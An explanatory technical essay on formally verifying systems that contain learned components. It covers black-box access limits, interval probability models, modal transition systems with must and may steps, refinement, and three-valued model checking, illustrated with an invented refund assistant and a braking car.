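# Specifying learned AI components by what they must do and what they may do

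## What can be known about a learned component whose internals cannot be checked?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. The proof starts from a description of the system, which exists for a circuit or an ordinary program because somebody wrote it. Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training, such as the policy that steers a robot, the detector that finds pedestrians in a camera image, or a language model bought from another company. Nobody wrote down what such a component does in each situation, and often nobody outside the supplier can look inside it.

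The engineer still has to show that the whole system is safe. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tests its method on a typical case, automatic braking. A simulated car has to brake for obstacles, which it detects with YOLO11, a ready-made neural network that identifies objects in images. The method treats the network as a black box that can be run and observed but not opened. The brakes and control software are ordinary engineering. For the detector, one option is to replace an exact description with an interval behaviour specification, which states what the component must be able to do, what it may do, and the minimum and maximum probability of each action.

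### States, policies and properties

A state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what can happen next. For a lift in a five-floor building, that could be the floor it is on, whether its doors are open, and which floors have a call waiting. A transition system is the set of all states with labelled steps between them. A step labelled *up* leads from "floor 2, doors closed, call waiting on 4" to "floor 3, doors closed, call waiting on 4". This lift has 5 × 2 × 2⁵ = 320 states, few enough to draw on a large sheet of paper.

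The lift may have several steps available at once, and a policy is the rule that picks one. Formally, it is a function from a component's situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. "Go to the nearest waiting call" and whatever rule a neural network has learned from a year of lift traffic are both policies.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the lift moving with its doors open. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the lift answering every call. A finite recording can prove a breach of safety, because the breach happens at a definite moment, but it can't prove a breach of liveness, because the lift might still come after the recording ends. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The lift answers every call within three minutes" and "the car brakes within half a second"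 are both safety properties, because any failure happens at a definite moment, when the deadline passes.

Model checking decides such questions by search. Its inventors, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describe a tool with three parts in *Model Checking*: a language for stating requirements about time ("always", "eventually"), a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the states exhaustively. If the system fails a requirement, most tools return a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the requirement. For the lift with its nearest-call policy and the requirement that every call gets an answer, the counterexample would be a loop in which the lift keeps answering new calls on floors 1 and 2 while somebody on floor 5 waits for ever.

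The number of states limits the method, because a system of *n* processes with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states. A twenty-floor version of the lift has about 42 million, and Clarke and colleagues put the comfortable limit of plain enumeration at around a million. The method can handle much larger systems with abstraction, which drops detail that does not matter to the requirement, and with compact ways of storing large sets of states.

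### The missing description

All of this assumes that someone can list the steps. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry 2017, first published in July 2016) is an early account of what goes wrong when part of the system is learned. In it, a verifier takes three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property Φ. In traditional applications *S* is "precisely known", and the modelling work is mainly to make it smaller. With a trained network, the modelling has no such precise starting point. The size the paper treats as daunting, "thousands of parameters", is small by current standards.

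Two of their recommendations have lasted well. One is to state the requirement for the whole system, because "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write in mathematics but "recognise pedestrians" is not. The other is to include uncertainty about the learned component in the system model. They pointed to Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities range over sets. The interval models that engineers now use for detectors and policies are a simple case of these.

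### What each kind of access yields

The possible substitutes for the missing *S* depend on what the supplier provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access (weights, internal activations, the ability to retrain), black-box access (queries only), intermediate levels between the two, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and data about how the developer built the system. Another common case in engineering is access to a fixed log of past runs.

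Someone who has the weights can try to prove properties of the network itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the task, which is to show that no input in a given set leads to an output in a given unsafe set. The problem is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. They do not certify false claims, but they sometimes return no verdict.

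*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the yearly competition of these tools. Three tools solved all 186 problems on a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, in under two minutes per problem. Some of those problems once took days. The overall winner also solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Results were more mixed on other problem sets. The best tool solved 63.3% of a set of 60 problems that the proposer chose partly for their difficulty. The overall winner solved 61.5% of 200 problems on two small vision transformers (the architecture that language models also use). Another tool answered all 200, but almost none of those problems has a known violation, so the set would be unlikely to reveal a tool that wrongly answers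 "holds". The tool that answered all 200 also drew penalties for ten answers on other sets.

This progress is impressive but narrower than it may sound. The 18 problems on the big classifier test whether slight changes to the pixels of one particular picture can change the label, not whether the network recognises what it should. Less has been verified for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on the attention computation in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for a handful of sample inputs. An engineer can therefore have a component's internals on disk and still be unable to check them.

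The weights determine what the network computes but not which inputs it will receive, and a faster verifier would not fill that gap. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) proposes stating the assumptions about data explicitly in the verification task. Wing then asks how anyone can trust those assumptions, since they concern unseen data, and suggests checking them separately, for instance with statistical tools.

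Suppose now that the supplier offers only an interface, with no limit on queries. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a sound verifier limited to queries needs, in the worst case, a number of them proportional to the number of possible inputs. If one input remains untried, a component could give every answer seen so far and misbehave on that input alone. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) has about 3 × 10²³ possible prompts of exactly five tokens. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take roughly ten billion years.

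Queries still provide useful evidence. A single bad answer disproves a claim that the component never gives such answers, and testing on inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use supports a statistical bound on how often it fails. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should accept nothing less than black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues agree that such access is useful but describe its limitations: the auditor cannot study the model separately from any filter around it, the choice of questions biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

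A fixed log is weaker because the engineer no longer chooses the inputs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) starts from a log that contains, for each vehicle state and environment condition, a collection of sensor readings from that state under that condition. Running the perception network on these readings gives an estimate of how often it reports each value, and the estimates replace the sensor and network in a model of the whole vehicle. If the log has no readings from wet roads at dusk, the engineer can conclude nothing about that condition without assuming that it resembles one the log does cover.

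Documentation alone gives the engineer no evidence that can be checked against the component. It can contain information that queries would never reveal, such as what the training data left out. But an average accuracy of 97% on a data sheet does not bound the error rate in any particular state, since all the errors may occur at night. The best an engineer can do with a supplier's figure is to treat it as an assumption and prove a conditional claim, such as that the car stops in time if the detector misses at most a given number of obstacles at a given distance. *Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, likewise recommends that a verification result clearly identify its assumptions and limitations.

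### Between one exact model and none

In an invented example, a log holds 100 readings taken with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and the detector missed the obstacle in three of them. The obvious model has a miss probability of 0.03. If the car takes three readings and they are independent, it misses the obstacle in all three about once in 37,000 approaches.

But a hundred readings do not pin the rate down that well. The standard 95% confidence interval for three misses in a hundred runs from about 0.006 to 0.085, and at the upper end the triple miss comes about once in 1,600 approaches. Writing 0.03 into the model claims a precision that the data never had, and the model checker then computes an exact answer to the wrong question. (Successive camera frames of one scene are hardly independent either, so the true figure could be worse again.)

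The opposite approach is to specify nothing about the detector and let it output anything at any time. The checker then finds a run in which the detector misses the obstacle every time it looks and the car drives into the obstacle. This result is correct for the model but useless to the engineer. Seshia and colleagues similarly complained that traffic models allowing too many behaviours produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes pointless.

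A pair of bounds avoids both faults. A safety proof uses the upper bound, which limits what the component may do or how often it may fail. If the car is safe with the worst detector the bound allows, it is safe with the real one, provided the real one is within the bound. Engineers call a model conservative if it includes every behaviour of the real system. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds such a model from recorded runs of a vehicle. To be conservative, the model represents a set of probability distributions rather than a single one.

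The specification includes a lower bound on behaviour because a component can satisfy a safety requirement by doing nothing. For example, a lift that never moves satisfies the requirement not to move with its doors open. To prove that the lift answers calls, we must know that the component can do certain things, so a specification lists required steps (must-transitions) as well as permitted ones (may-transitions).

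The wider the gap between what a component must do and what it may do, the more likely the real component is to fall within it, but the less anyone can prove. How narrow an engineer can justifiably make the gap depends largely on how much access they have to the component.

### Three things called an interval

The word "interval" has three uses in this field, and papers switch between them without warning.

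- An interval of behaviour runs from the set of steps a component must offer to the larger set it may offer. Its ends are sets, not numbers. A lift controller that finds a call waiting must be able to travel to it, may pause first, and may not move with the doors open. Nothing here concerns how often it pauses.
- An interval of probability has two numbers as its ends, such as 0.006 and 0.085 for the chance of a missed obstacle. This is the meaning in "interval Markov decision process", the kind of model that *Conservative Perception Models* builds for the braking car.
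- A box is a range of inputs: distances from 20 to 25 metres together with speeds from 10 to 12 metres per second, or every picture whose pixels differ from a given one by at most 1/255 of full brightness. Most of the competition problems that Ladner and colleagues describe take boxes as their input sets. "Interval bound propagation", a technique in the same report, pushes a box through a network layer by layer to get a box that contains all the outputs.

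One model can use all three. An engineer might divide the range of distances into boxes, treat each box as one state, list the reports that the detector must and may give there, and assign each report a lowest and a highest probability. Larger boxes mean fewer states to search, but each box then combines distances at which the detector performs differently, so the probability intervals must be wide enough to cover all of them.

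## How does a specification separate what a component must do from what it may do?

Suppose a shop buys a refund assistant built on a language model. The supplier does not disclose the model's internals, so the shop writes down the behaviour it will accept. It describes the assistant using three states: Idle, when it is waiting for a customer; Open, when it has a refund request to deal with; and Checked, when it has looked up the order in the shop's records. A request moves the assistant from Idle to Open, a check moves it from Open to Checked, and a reply moves it from Checked back to Idle.

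The shop requires those three steps. It allows the assistant to pay a refund after a check, or to ask for a receipt while a request is open, but requires neither. It forbids refunds on unchecked orders.

The assistant is an invented example, but the theory that fits it comes from software design and predates language models. *Modal Transition Systems* (Křetínský, 2014) mentions an early industrial use in an air-traffic system at Heathrow. No one appears to have published a full specification of this kind for a large learned model.

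### Why one kind of step is not enough

If the shop sent the supplier an ordinary transition system showing all five steps, the supplier couldn't tell which steps were required and which were optional. On a strict reading (bisimulation), the assistant must offer exactly the steps shown at every point, so an assistant that never asks for receipts fails, even though the shop would accept it. On a loose reading (simulation), the assistant may offer any selection of the steps shown, so an assistant that ignores every customer passes. Deleting the two optional steps doesn't help, because the strict reading then rules out every assistant that pays refunds.

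In *A modal process logic*, Larsen and Thomsen (1988) wanted to reduce the correctness of a combined system to simpler problems about its components. To allow this, the description of one component or aspect has to leave other behaviour open, which an exact drawing can't do. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with two drawings of a sensor. In the first, the sensor receives a request, polls a value and reports it. In the second, it polls a value and logs it. Both drawings are sensible, but no device can match both exactly, because the first leaves out logging and the second leaves out requests and reports.

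Larsen and Thomsen gave a specification two sets of steps, which Larsen's *Modal Specifications* calls the necessary and the admissible transitions.

### The definition

A modal transition system has a set of states *S*, one of them the start, a set of actions Σ, and two sets of steps, *must* and *may*, with

*must* ⊆ *may* ⊆ *S* × Σ × *S*.

Each step is a triple: the state it leaves, the action, and the state it reaches. The first inclusion means that the specification permits whatever it requires. The refund assistant's specification starts in Idle and has these steps:

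| From | Action | To | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | request | Open | required |
| Open | check | Checked | required |
| Open | ask for a receipt | Open | optional |
| Checked | reply | Idle | required |
| Checked | refund | Idle | optional |

Three states and five actions give 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 possible triples. The specification requires three of them, leaves two optional and forbids the other 40, including the refund from Open to Idle.

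Under the definition, every must-transition is also a may-transition, so all five steps in the table are may-transitions. Because this often confuses people, Basile (2023), in *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems*, instead defines necessary steps and optional steps as separate sets.

### Refinement, clause by clause

An implementation is a modal transition system in which *must* and *may* are the same set, so nothing is optional. It is still a model, and Antonik and colleagues point out that a real system has aspects that no such description captures. For the assistant, these would include its tone and response time.

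Refinement is the test of whether one description meets another. Let *P* be the more detailed description, which could be an implementation, and *Q* the looser one. *P* refines *Q* if we can find a set *R* of pairs (*p*, *q*), each made of a state of *P* and a state of *Q*, that contains the pair of start states and satisfies two clauses for every pair in it:

1. If *P* has a may-transition from *p* to *p′* with action *a*, then *Q* has a may-transition from *q* to some *q′* with the same action, and (*p′*, *q′*) is in *R*.
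2. If *Q* has a must-transition from *q* to *q′* with action *a*, then *P* has a must-transition from *p* to some *p′* with the same action, and (*p′*, *q′*) is in *R*.

Clause 1 stops *P* from adding anything *Q* forbids, and clause 2 stops it from dropping anything *Q* requires. Both clauses also apply to the states that the steps reach, so the comparison continues for as long as the component runs.

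Three assistants each have their own states Idle, Open and Checked. The frugal assistant offers request, check and reply, and never refunds. To show that it passes, we pair each of its states with the specification's state of the same name. Clause 1 then holds because the specification permits all three steps, and clause 2 holds because the assistant offers every required step.

The careful assistant also offers a refund from Checked. This gives Clause 1 one more step to match, and the optional refund in the specification matches it, so this assistant passes too.

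The hasty assistant has the three required steps and a refund from Open to Idle. Clause 2 holds, but clause 1 fails at (Open, Open) because the specification has no refund from Open. No other choice of *R* works, because *R* must contain the start pair (Idle, Idle), and the request step then requires it to contain (Open, Open) as well.

A program can reach the same result by elimination. It starts with all nine pairs of states and repeatedly deletes every pair that breaks a clause. For the hasty assistant, the first round removes seven pairs and leaves (Idle, Idle) and (Checked, Checked). The second round removes (Idle, Idle) because its request step now leads to a deleted pair, and the third removes (Checked, Checked) for a similar reason. The start pair has been deleted, so the assistant fails. For state sets of size *m* and *n*, there are only *mn* pairs to delete, so the method takes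 polynomial time.

An implementation can have more states than its specification. For example, an assistant that asks for a receipt at most once per request needs two Open states, one for before it has asked and one for after, and both pair with the specification's single Open state. Other assistants might ask at most twice, three times, or any other number of times, so even this small specification has infinitely many implementations.

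One specification can also refine another. For example, the shop might make the refund from Checked a required step and forbid asking for receipts. The new specification refines the old one, and because refinement is transitive, any assistant that meets the new one also meets the old. The two readings of the ordinary drawing are special cases of refinement. Křetínský notes that refinement is simulation between systems with no must-transitions and bisimulation between implementations.

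### "Must" means that a step is available

If the careful assistant also has the optional receipt step, it still passes, but it can now ask one customer for a receipt over and over and never check the order. The specification requires *check* to be available in Open, and it is available the whole time, even though the assistant never takes it. Similarly, an assistant that offers both reply and refund in Checked could refund every time and never reply.

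It also matters who takes each step. The customer makes the request, so requiring that step means an idle assistant can't turn a customer away. According to Antonik and colleagues, some theories of component interfaces make every input required and every output allowed but not required. The shop's specification is more demanding because it also requires *check* and *reply*, which are steps the assistant takes.

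The shop can prevent the assistant from asking for a receipt endlessly by changing what it permits. It adds a state Reminded, permits *ask for a receipt* as a step from Open to Reminded, and permits only *check* from Reminded. After asking once, the assistant can only check or stop.

*Refinement for Transition Systems with Responses* (Carbone, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2012) changes the meaning of "must" to "must eventually". Each state has a set of actions that must still happen, and a run may end only in a state where this set is empty. An action can therefore be required in a state that does not yet permit it. In the paper's example, once a doctor prescribes medicine, a nurse must eventually perform the step *give*, but can do so only after the doctor has signed. In the refund example, entering Open would require the assistant to reply eventually.

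Under the new meaning, the usual refinement relation no longer prevents deadlocks. One refinement of the medicine example removes the doctor's option to sign, which leaves the nurse with a required step that can never happen. Carbone and colleagues therefore define a "safe" refinement as one that does not introduce a deadlock.

### When specifications conflict

A specification is consistent if it has at least one implementation. Every modal transition system is consistent, because an implementation can keep the required steps and drop the optional ones. For the refund specification, that implementation is the frugal assistant.

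Several specifications can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible, so checking them two at a time can miss the conflict. Suppose the table above came from customer services. The legal department adds that a refund must be available once the assistant has checked an order, and the fraud department adds that the assistant must never refund. Both departments permit everything else. The careful assistant satisfies customer services and legal, and the frugal one satisfies customer services and fraud. An assistant that never checks an order or gives a refund satisfies legal and fraud. But no assistant satisfies all three departments, because customer services requires that a check can happen, legal requires a refund to be available after it, and fraud forbids the refund.

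*Modal and Mixed Specifications* (2010) proves that the general problem of deciding whether a finite set of specifications has a common implementation is EXPTIME-complete. This means the problem can be solved in time exponential in the size of the specifications, but no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Antonik and colleagues suggest also using common implementations to look for flaws. Somebody writes the flaw as a specification, for instance that the assistant must be able to issue a refund immediately after a request. This specification and the shop's have no common implementation, so no assistant that meets the shop's specification has the flaw.

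A mixed specification drops the rule that every step a component *must* take is also one it *may* take, so it can require a step that it also forbids. Antonik and colleagues give two reasons to allow this. First, a single document can record conflicting demands, and a consistency check then shows whether they can be reconciled. Second, when the specification is a simplified model of an existing program, choosing the *must* and *may* steps independently can make the model more precise.

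A specification can be consistent even if a required step has no permitted counterpart, as an example of Křetínský's shows. In a version adapted to the assistant, the specification requires a *check* from Open to a state in which refund and reply are both optional. It permits *check* only to two other states, one that requires a refund and forbids a reply, and one that requires a reply and forbids a refund. An assistant's own *check* step must satisfy both the required target and one of the permitted targets, so the assistant can always check an open request, and after each check it can either refund or reply, but not both. A plain modal transition system cannot express this.

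The extra freedom has a price. *Modal and Mixed Specifications* proves that for mixed specifications even consistency is EXPTIME-complete.

### Specifications that mean the same but fail the test

Under another natural definition, *P* is a tighter specification than *Q* if every implementation of *P* is also an implementation of *Q*. Researchers call this thorough refinement, and they call the two-clause relation modal refinement when they need to distinguish the two. Modal refinement implies thorough refinement by transitivity, but the converse is false, as Antonik and colleagues show with an example due to Harald Fecher.

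We can adapt it to the assistant by leaving out replies and receipts for now and making checking optional. The specification Loose permits a check, after which a refund is optional. The specification Split permits a check that leads to a state Pay, where a refund is required, and a check that leads to a state Deny, where a refund is forbidden.

Any actual assistant that has just made a check either offers a refund or doesn't. We can pair its state with Pay if it does and with Deny if it doesn't, so Loose and Split have the same implementations. Split also refines Loose, because Pay and Deny each settle the optional refund.

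However, Loose does not refine Split. Its state after the check, where the refund is still optional, would have to pair with Pay or Deny. Pairing it with Pay breaks clause 2, because Pay requires a refund and Loose does not. Pairing it with Deny breaks clause 1, because Loose permits a refund and Deny does not. So the test fails in one direction although the two specifications have the same meaning.

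If modal refinement holds between two specifications, so does the inclusion, but the inclusion may therefore still hold when refinement fails. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the verdicts on the three assistants, because an implementation of a specification is defined as a component that passes the two-clause test.

The exact answer costs far more to compute:

| Question | Modal specifications | Mixed specifications |
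|---|---|---|
| Does *P* modally refine *Q*? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does *P* thoroughly refine *Q*? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is the specification consistent? | always yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Do several specifications have a common implementation? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The entry for thorough refinement of modal specifications was settled last. In 2008, Antonik and colleagues thought the problem was probably easier than EXPTIME. The following year, Křetínský and three co-authors published a proof that it is EXPTIME-complete.

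In many practical cases the quicker test is also exact. Fahrenberg, Legay and Traonouez (2014), in *Structural Refinement for the Modal nu-Calculus*, note that the two kinds of refinement agree for deterministic specifications. It is enough for the looser specification to be deterministic, meaning that no state has two permitted steps with the same action. The shop's specification meets this condition, but Split doesn't because one of its states has two *check* steps.

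If the looser specification is not deterministic, an engineer can merge the states that the same sequence of actions can reach. The merged specification is deterministic and at least as permissive as the original. If *P* fails the quick test against the merged version, then *P* has an implementation that the original excludes. If *P* fails against the original but passes against the merged version, the result is inconclusive. This happens with Loose and Split, because merging Pay and Deny gives back a state with an optional refund. *On Refinements of Boolean and Parametric Modal Transition Systems* (Křetínský and Sickert, 2013) extends the merging technique to richer kinds of specification.

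Basile looked for a refinement relation that is both exact and efficient to compute. A branching choice like the one in Split can be a decision that the designer has left open, or it can be chance that every implementation should keep, as in a coin toss, where refinement should not remove the possibility of tails. Modal transition systems represent both in the same way. Basile's proposal treats every such choice as one to keep, so an implementation that switches off an optional action must switch it off in all the states that the same actions can reach. But Basile also found a counterexample, in which the new relation accepts one specification as a refinement of another even though some implementations of the first are not implementations of the second. The paper left open the problem of finding a relation that is both exact and efficient.

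### Choices that plain must and may cannot express

Suppose the shop replaces *reply* with *refuse*, and wants an assistant that can do at least one of *refund* and *refuse* after a check. If the specification makes both steps optional, it admits an assistant that gets stuck in Checked, but if it makes both required, it excludes an assistant that can only refuse.

No plain modal transition system can admit both an assistant that can only refund and one that can only refuse, yet exclude the stuck assistant, which can do neither. Admitting the first means the specification can't require *refuse*, and admitting the second means it can't require *refund*. With neither action required, the specification also admits the stuck assistant. *Hennessy-Milner Logic with Greatest Fixed Points as a Complete Behavioural Specification Theory* (Beneš, Delahaye and colleagues, 2013) gives this argument for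 a similar example.

A disjunctive modal transition system solves this by making each requirement a set of steps from a state. An implementation must offer at least one step from the set. For Checked, the set is {refund to Idle, refuse to Idle}. An ordinary must-transition is a set with one member. Under the revised clause 2 of refinement, for every set that *Q* requires, *P* must require a set whose every member matches some member of *Q*'s set. A supplier can therefore narrow {refund, refuse} to {refuse}, but can't widen it to {refund, refuse, ask for a receipt}.

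An acceptance automaton instead lists, for each state, every combination of steps that an implementation may offer there. For "at least one", the list at the state Checked is {refund}, {refuse} and {refund, refuse}. Deleting {refund, refuse} changes the requirement to "exactly one". When *P* refines *Q*, every combination on *P*'s list must correspond to a combination on *Q*'s list, with each step in either combination matched by a step in the other.

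A disjunctive system can also express "exactly one", using the device from Split. The shop requires a check that leads to at least one of two states, permits no other check, and lets each state offer only one outcome. Beneš and colleagues prove that disjunctive systems and acceptance automata can describe exactly the same sets of implementations, provided that a disjunctive system may have several start states. However, translating in either direction can make a specification exponentially larger. For example, requiring "at least one" of ten alternatives takes a single set of ten steps in a disjunctive system, but a list of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations in an acceptance automaton.

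Some choices also have to stay the same over time. Křetínský uses the example of a traffic light that may or may not show yellow between green and red, depending on the country. A specification that requires exactly one of the two behaviours at each change still allows a light that shows yellow every other time. The shop has the same problem if it wants an assistant that may ask for a receipt either on every request or on none. A parametric modal transition system handles this with a named yes-or-no parameter. An implementation sets the parameter once, and that setting determines the choice everywhere.

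Checking modal refinement still takes polynomial time for disjunctive systems, but Křetínský and Sickert report that for parametric ones it is complete for the fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy, so researchers do not expect a polynomial-time method to exist. In their experiments, translating the question into a logical formula and running a standard solver on it scaled well where a direct search was infeasible.

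None of these extensions can express "the assistant eventually replies". This is a liveness property, and Fahrenberg and colleagues describe the logic that matches disjunctive systems in expressive power as the safety fragment of a larger logic. Adding a deadline would help, but the specification would then have to include numbers.

Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, assign numerical intervals to the steps. In their example, an email system must receive and deliver messages and may check them in between. Receiving must take between one and three units of time, and a check may take up to five. A refinement can narrow these intervals but not widen them.

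When a specification includes numbers, a pass-or-fail verdict is too crude, because it fails a system that takes one unit too long to receive a message just as it fails one that can go on checking a message forever without delivering it. Bauer and colleagues therefore replace the verdict with a distance, which is zero for a perfect refinement and grows with the size of the numerical errors, with later errors counting for less. A wrong step makes the distance infinite. An assistant that replies a minute late is therefore a small distance from the shop's specification, while the hasty assistant is infinitely far from it.

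## What can be proved about a system when one component is only bounded?

The shop's specification allows infinitely many assistants, and the shop will run one of them without knowing which. An ordinary model checker takes one fully determined system and returns true or false. When a specification has optional steps, some conforming assistants may have a property that others lack, so three-valued model checking can also return unknown. True means that every conforming assistant has the property, false means that none does, and unknown establishes neither.

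### Evaluating a property step by step

Requirements about behaviour over time come down to two kinds of statement about a state: that all next states satisfy some condition *p*, or that some next state does. In an ordinary transition system, the same steps decide both. In a modal transition system, the steps that count depend on the statement and on the verdict:

| Statement | True if | False if |
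|---|---|---|
| All next states satisfy *p* | *p* is true after every may-transition | *p* is false after some must-transition |
| Some next state satisfies *p* | *p* is true after some must-transition | *p* is false after every may-transition |

An implementation can include any permitted step, so proving that all next states satisfy *p* requires checking every may-transition. It can also leave out any optional step, so only a must-transition can prove that some next state satisfies *p*. For the same reason, only a must-transition to a state that violates *p* can refute the claim about all next states. A claim that can be neither proved nor refuted is unknown.

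*Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) gives the full set of rules. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown alone. "Or" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. "And" is true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and otherwise unknown. "Always *p*" is true if *p* is true in every state along every path of may-transitions, and false if a path of must-transitions reaches a state where *p* is false.

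To apply this to the refund assistant, we label the state Checked with the fact "order checked". We also take "a refund is available" to mean "some refund step leaves this state". This is true if the specification requires such a step, false if it forbids all of them, and unknown if the step is optional.

*No refund without a check* means that in every reachable state, either the order is checked or no refund is available. Idle and Open permit no refund, so the condition holds there. In Checked, it is unknown whether a refund is available, but the condition holds because the order is checked. The permitted steps lead to no other states, so the verdict is true.

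*A refund can happen.* This property requires a path from Idle to a state where a refund is available. The required steps *request* and *check* lead to Checked, but the refund there is optional. The specification therefore neither guarantees that a refund can happen nor rules it out, so the verdict is unknown. This is correct because the frugal assistant never refunds and the careful one can.

The property *a reply is impossible after a check* is false for every conforming assistant. The same two required steps lead to Checked, where the specification also requires a reply step, so every conforming assistant can reply after a check.

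The verdict on the liveness property "an open request eventually gets a reply" is also unknown. The verdict can't be true because the specification permits the endless requests for a receipt, and it can't be false because the only required steps from Open lead to a check and then a reply.

If the verdict on the model is true or false, the same verdict holds for the real component. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues rely on a theorem to this effect, which requires the model and the system behind it to satisfy what amounts to the two clauses of refinement and to agree on the labels.

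In their paper, the system being modeled is known but too big to search, so they build the model by merging its states into groups. Group *A* has a may-transition to group *B* if at least one state in *A* has a step into *B*, and a must-transition if every state in *A* has one. Bigger groups make a smaller model but tend to lose must-transitions. If the verdict is unknown, the method finds the group responsible, splits it (for instance into states that have the doubtful step and states that don't) and checks again. This process may never reach a definite verdict.

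The shop can't use that remedy because it can't look inside the assistant to see which states have the step. It has to tighten the specification instead, for example by requiring the refund, and then find a supplier who will meet the tighter version.

### Unknown verdicts on which every implementation agrees

Every assistant satisfies the statement "after a check, either a refund is available or it is not". Under the step-by-step rules, however, the statement is unknown, because its first half and the negation of that half are both unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown.

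A requirement that looks sensible can also get the verdict "unknown" when no version of the program can meet it. Antonik and colleagues describe a small program with two variables and three moments. The variable *x* is odd at the first and last moments and even at the second. The variable *y* is even at the first and last, and its value at the second depends on a function that nobody has written yet. The requirement is that *y* is odd at some moment and that *x* is odd whenever *y* is. If *y* is odd at the second moment, the second half of the requirement fails, and if it is even, the first half fails. The requirement therefore fails either way, but each half is unknown when taken alone, so the verdict on the whole is unknown.

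In both cases the formula uses one undecided fact twice, and the evaluation does not track that the two uses must agree. The rules can therefore return unknown where the truth is definite, but they never return true for a property that some implementation lacks.

Generalised model checking is the exact alternative. It determines whether at least one implementation of a specification has a given property. An engineer runs it once for the property and once for its negation. If only the first check finds such an implementation, every implementation has the property. If only the second does, none has it. If both do, whether the property holds depends on which conforming component is used.

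The exact answer can take much more computation than the step-by-step rules. Those rules take about as much as ordinary model checking, because a tool can get the verdict from two ordinary runs, one that counts every undecided fact against the property and one that counts it in favour. Generalised model checking, which computes the exact answer, is EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula for CTL, a standard logic for properties such as "a refund can happen". Antonik and colleagues explain this difficulty using a specification that permits everything. Every system implements that specification, so asking whether some implementation satisfies a formula is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable at all, which is already EXPTIME-complete.

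The quick step-by-step check is often exact. Antonik and colleagues looked at a public collection of requirement patterns that engineers use. For many of them, such as "*p* never happens between *q* and *r*", the check returns true whenever every implementation has the property. The remaining patterns need a small rewording first.

"No alarm before a fault" is a pattern of the second kind. In a version of their example, the alarm sounds in the first state, where there may or may not be a fault, and there is never an alarm or a fault after that. The requirement holds either way. If there is a fault in the first state, the alarm did not come before it. If there isn't, no fault ever occurs, so no alarm can come before one. But the usual formula contains the clause "there is no fault from now on", which is unknown in the first state. Changing the clause to "there is no fault from the next state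 on" keeps the meaning of the whole formula the same and makes the clause definitely true, so the step-by-step verdict also becomes true.

### Properties of single runs are cheaper

"A refund can happen" describes which steps are available, whereas we can judge "every refund follows a check" on one run at a time. Properties we can judge this way are called linear-time properties and are usually written in LTL. They include most safety requirements.

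Beneš, Černá and Křetínský (2011), in *Modal Transition Systems: Composition and LTL Model Checking*, prove that LTL properties have a much easier exact check. A tool can check whether every implementation satisfies an LTL property by treating all the may-transitions as ordinary transitions and running an ordinary LTL model check. Any infinite run of any implementation is also a run of this larger system. The larger system is itself an implementation, the one that offers everything the specification permits, so any run in it that violates the property is a real counterexample. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking. The best known method takes time linear in the size of the specification and exponential in the length of the formula, which is usually short.

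The opposite question, whether some implementation has the property, is far harder:

| Question | LTL (single runs) | CTL (available steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Does every implementation have the property? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some implementation have it? | 2-EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

A 2-EXPTIME problem can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ passes 10¹⁹ at *n* = 6. The problem is hard because it has the form of a game. A designer chooses which optional steps to build, and an opponent then chooses a run through the result and tries to break the property. When the answer is yes, the algorithm also produces a winning strategy for the designer, which translates into an implementation. The shop could use that implementation for a part of the system that it builds itself.

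An earlier method, used in a published tool, was supposed to answer this question in PSPACE for implementations that never get stuck. Beneš, Černá and Křetínský give a small specification for which both the method and the tool wrongly report that an implementation exists. Their lower bound also makes an easy repair unlikely.

The condition about getting stuck matters. If only infinite runs count, the complexity of deciding whether some implementation has the property drops to PSPACE, because an implementation that soon stops has no infinite runs and so trivially satisfies every property of them.

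### Two components running together

Suppose the shop connects the assistant to another supplier's payment service, which is also a black box. The service has two states, Ready and Paying. In Ready, it must accept a refund, which takes it to Paying. In Paying, it must be able to confirm the payment and may be able to decline it. Either step takes it back to Ready.

The composed specification has a state for each pair of component states, such as (Checked, Ready). Its steps follow two rules:

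- If both components have an action in their vocabulary, they take it together. The composed specification permits the joint step if both specifications permit it, and requires it if both require it.
- If only one component has the action, it moves alone and the other stays where it is. The step stays required or optional, as it was before.

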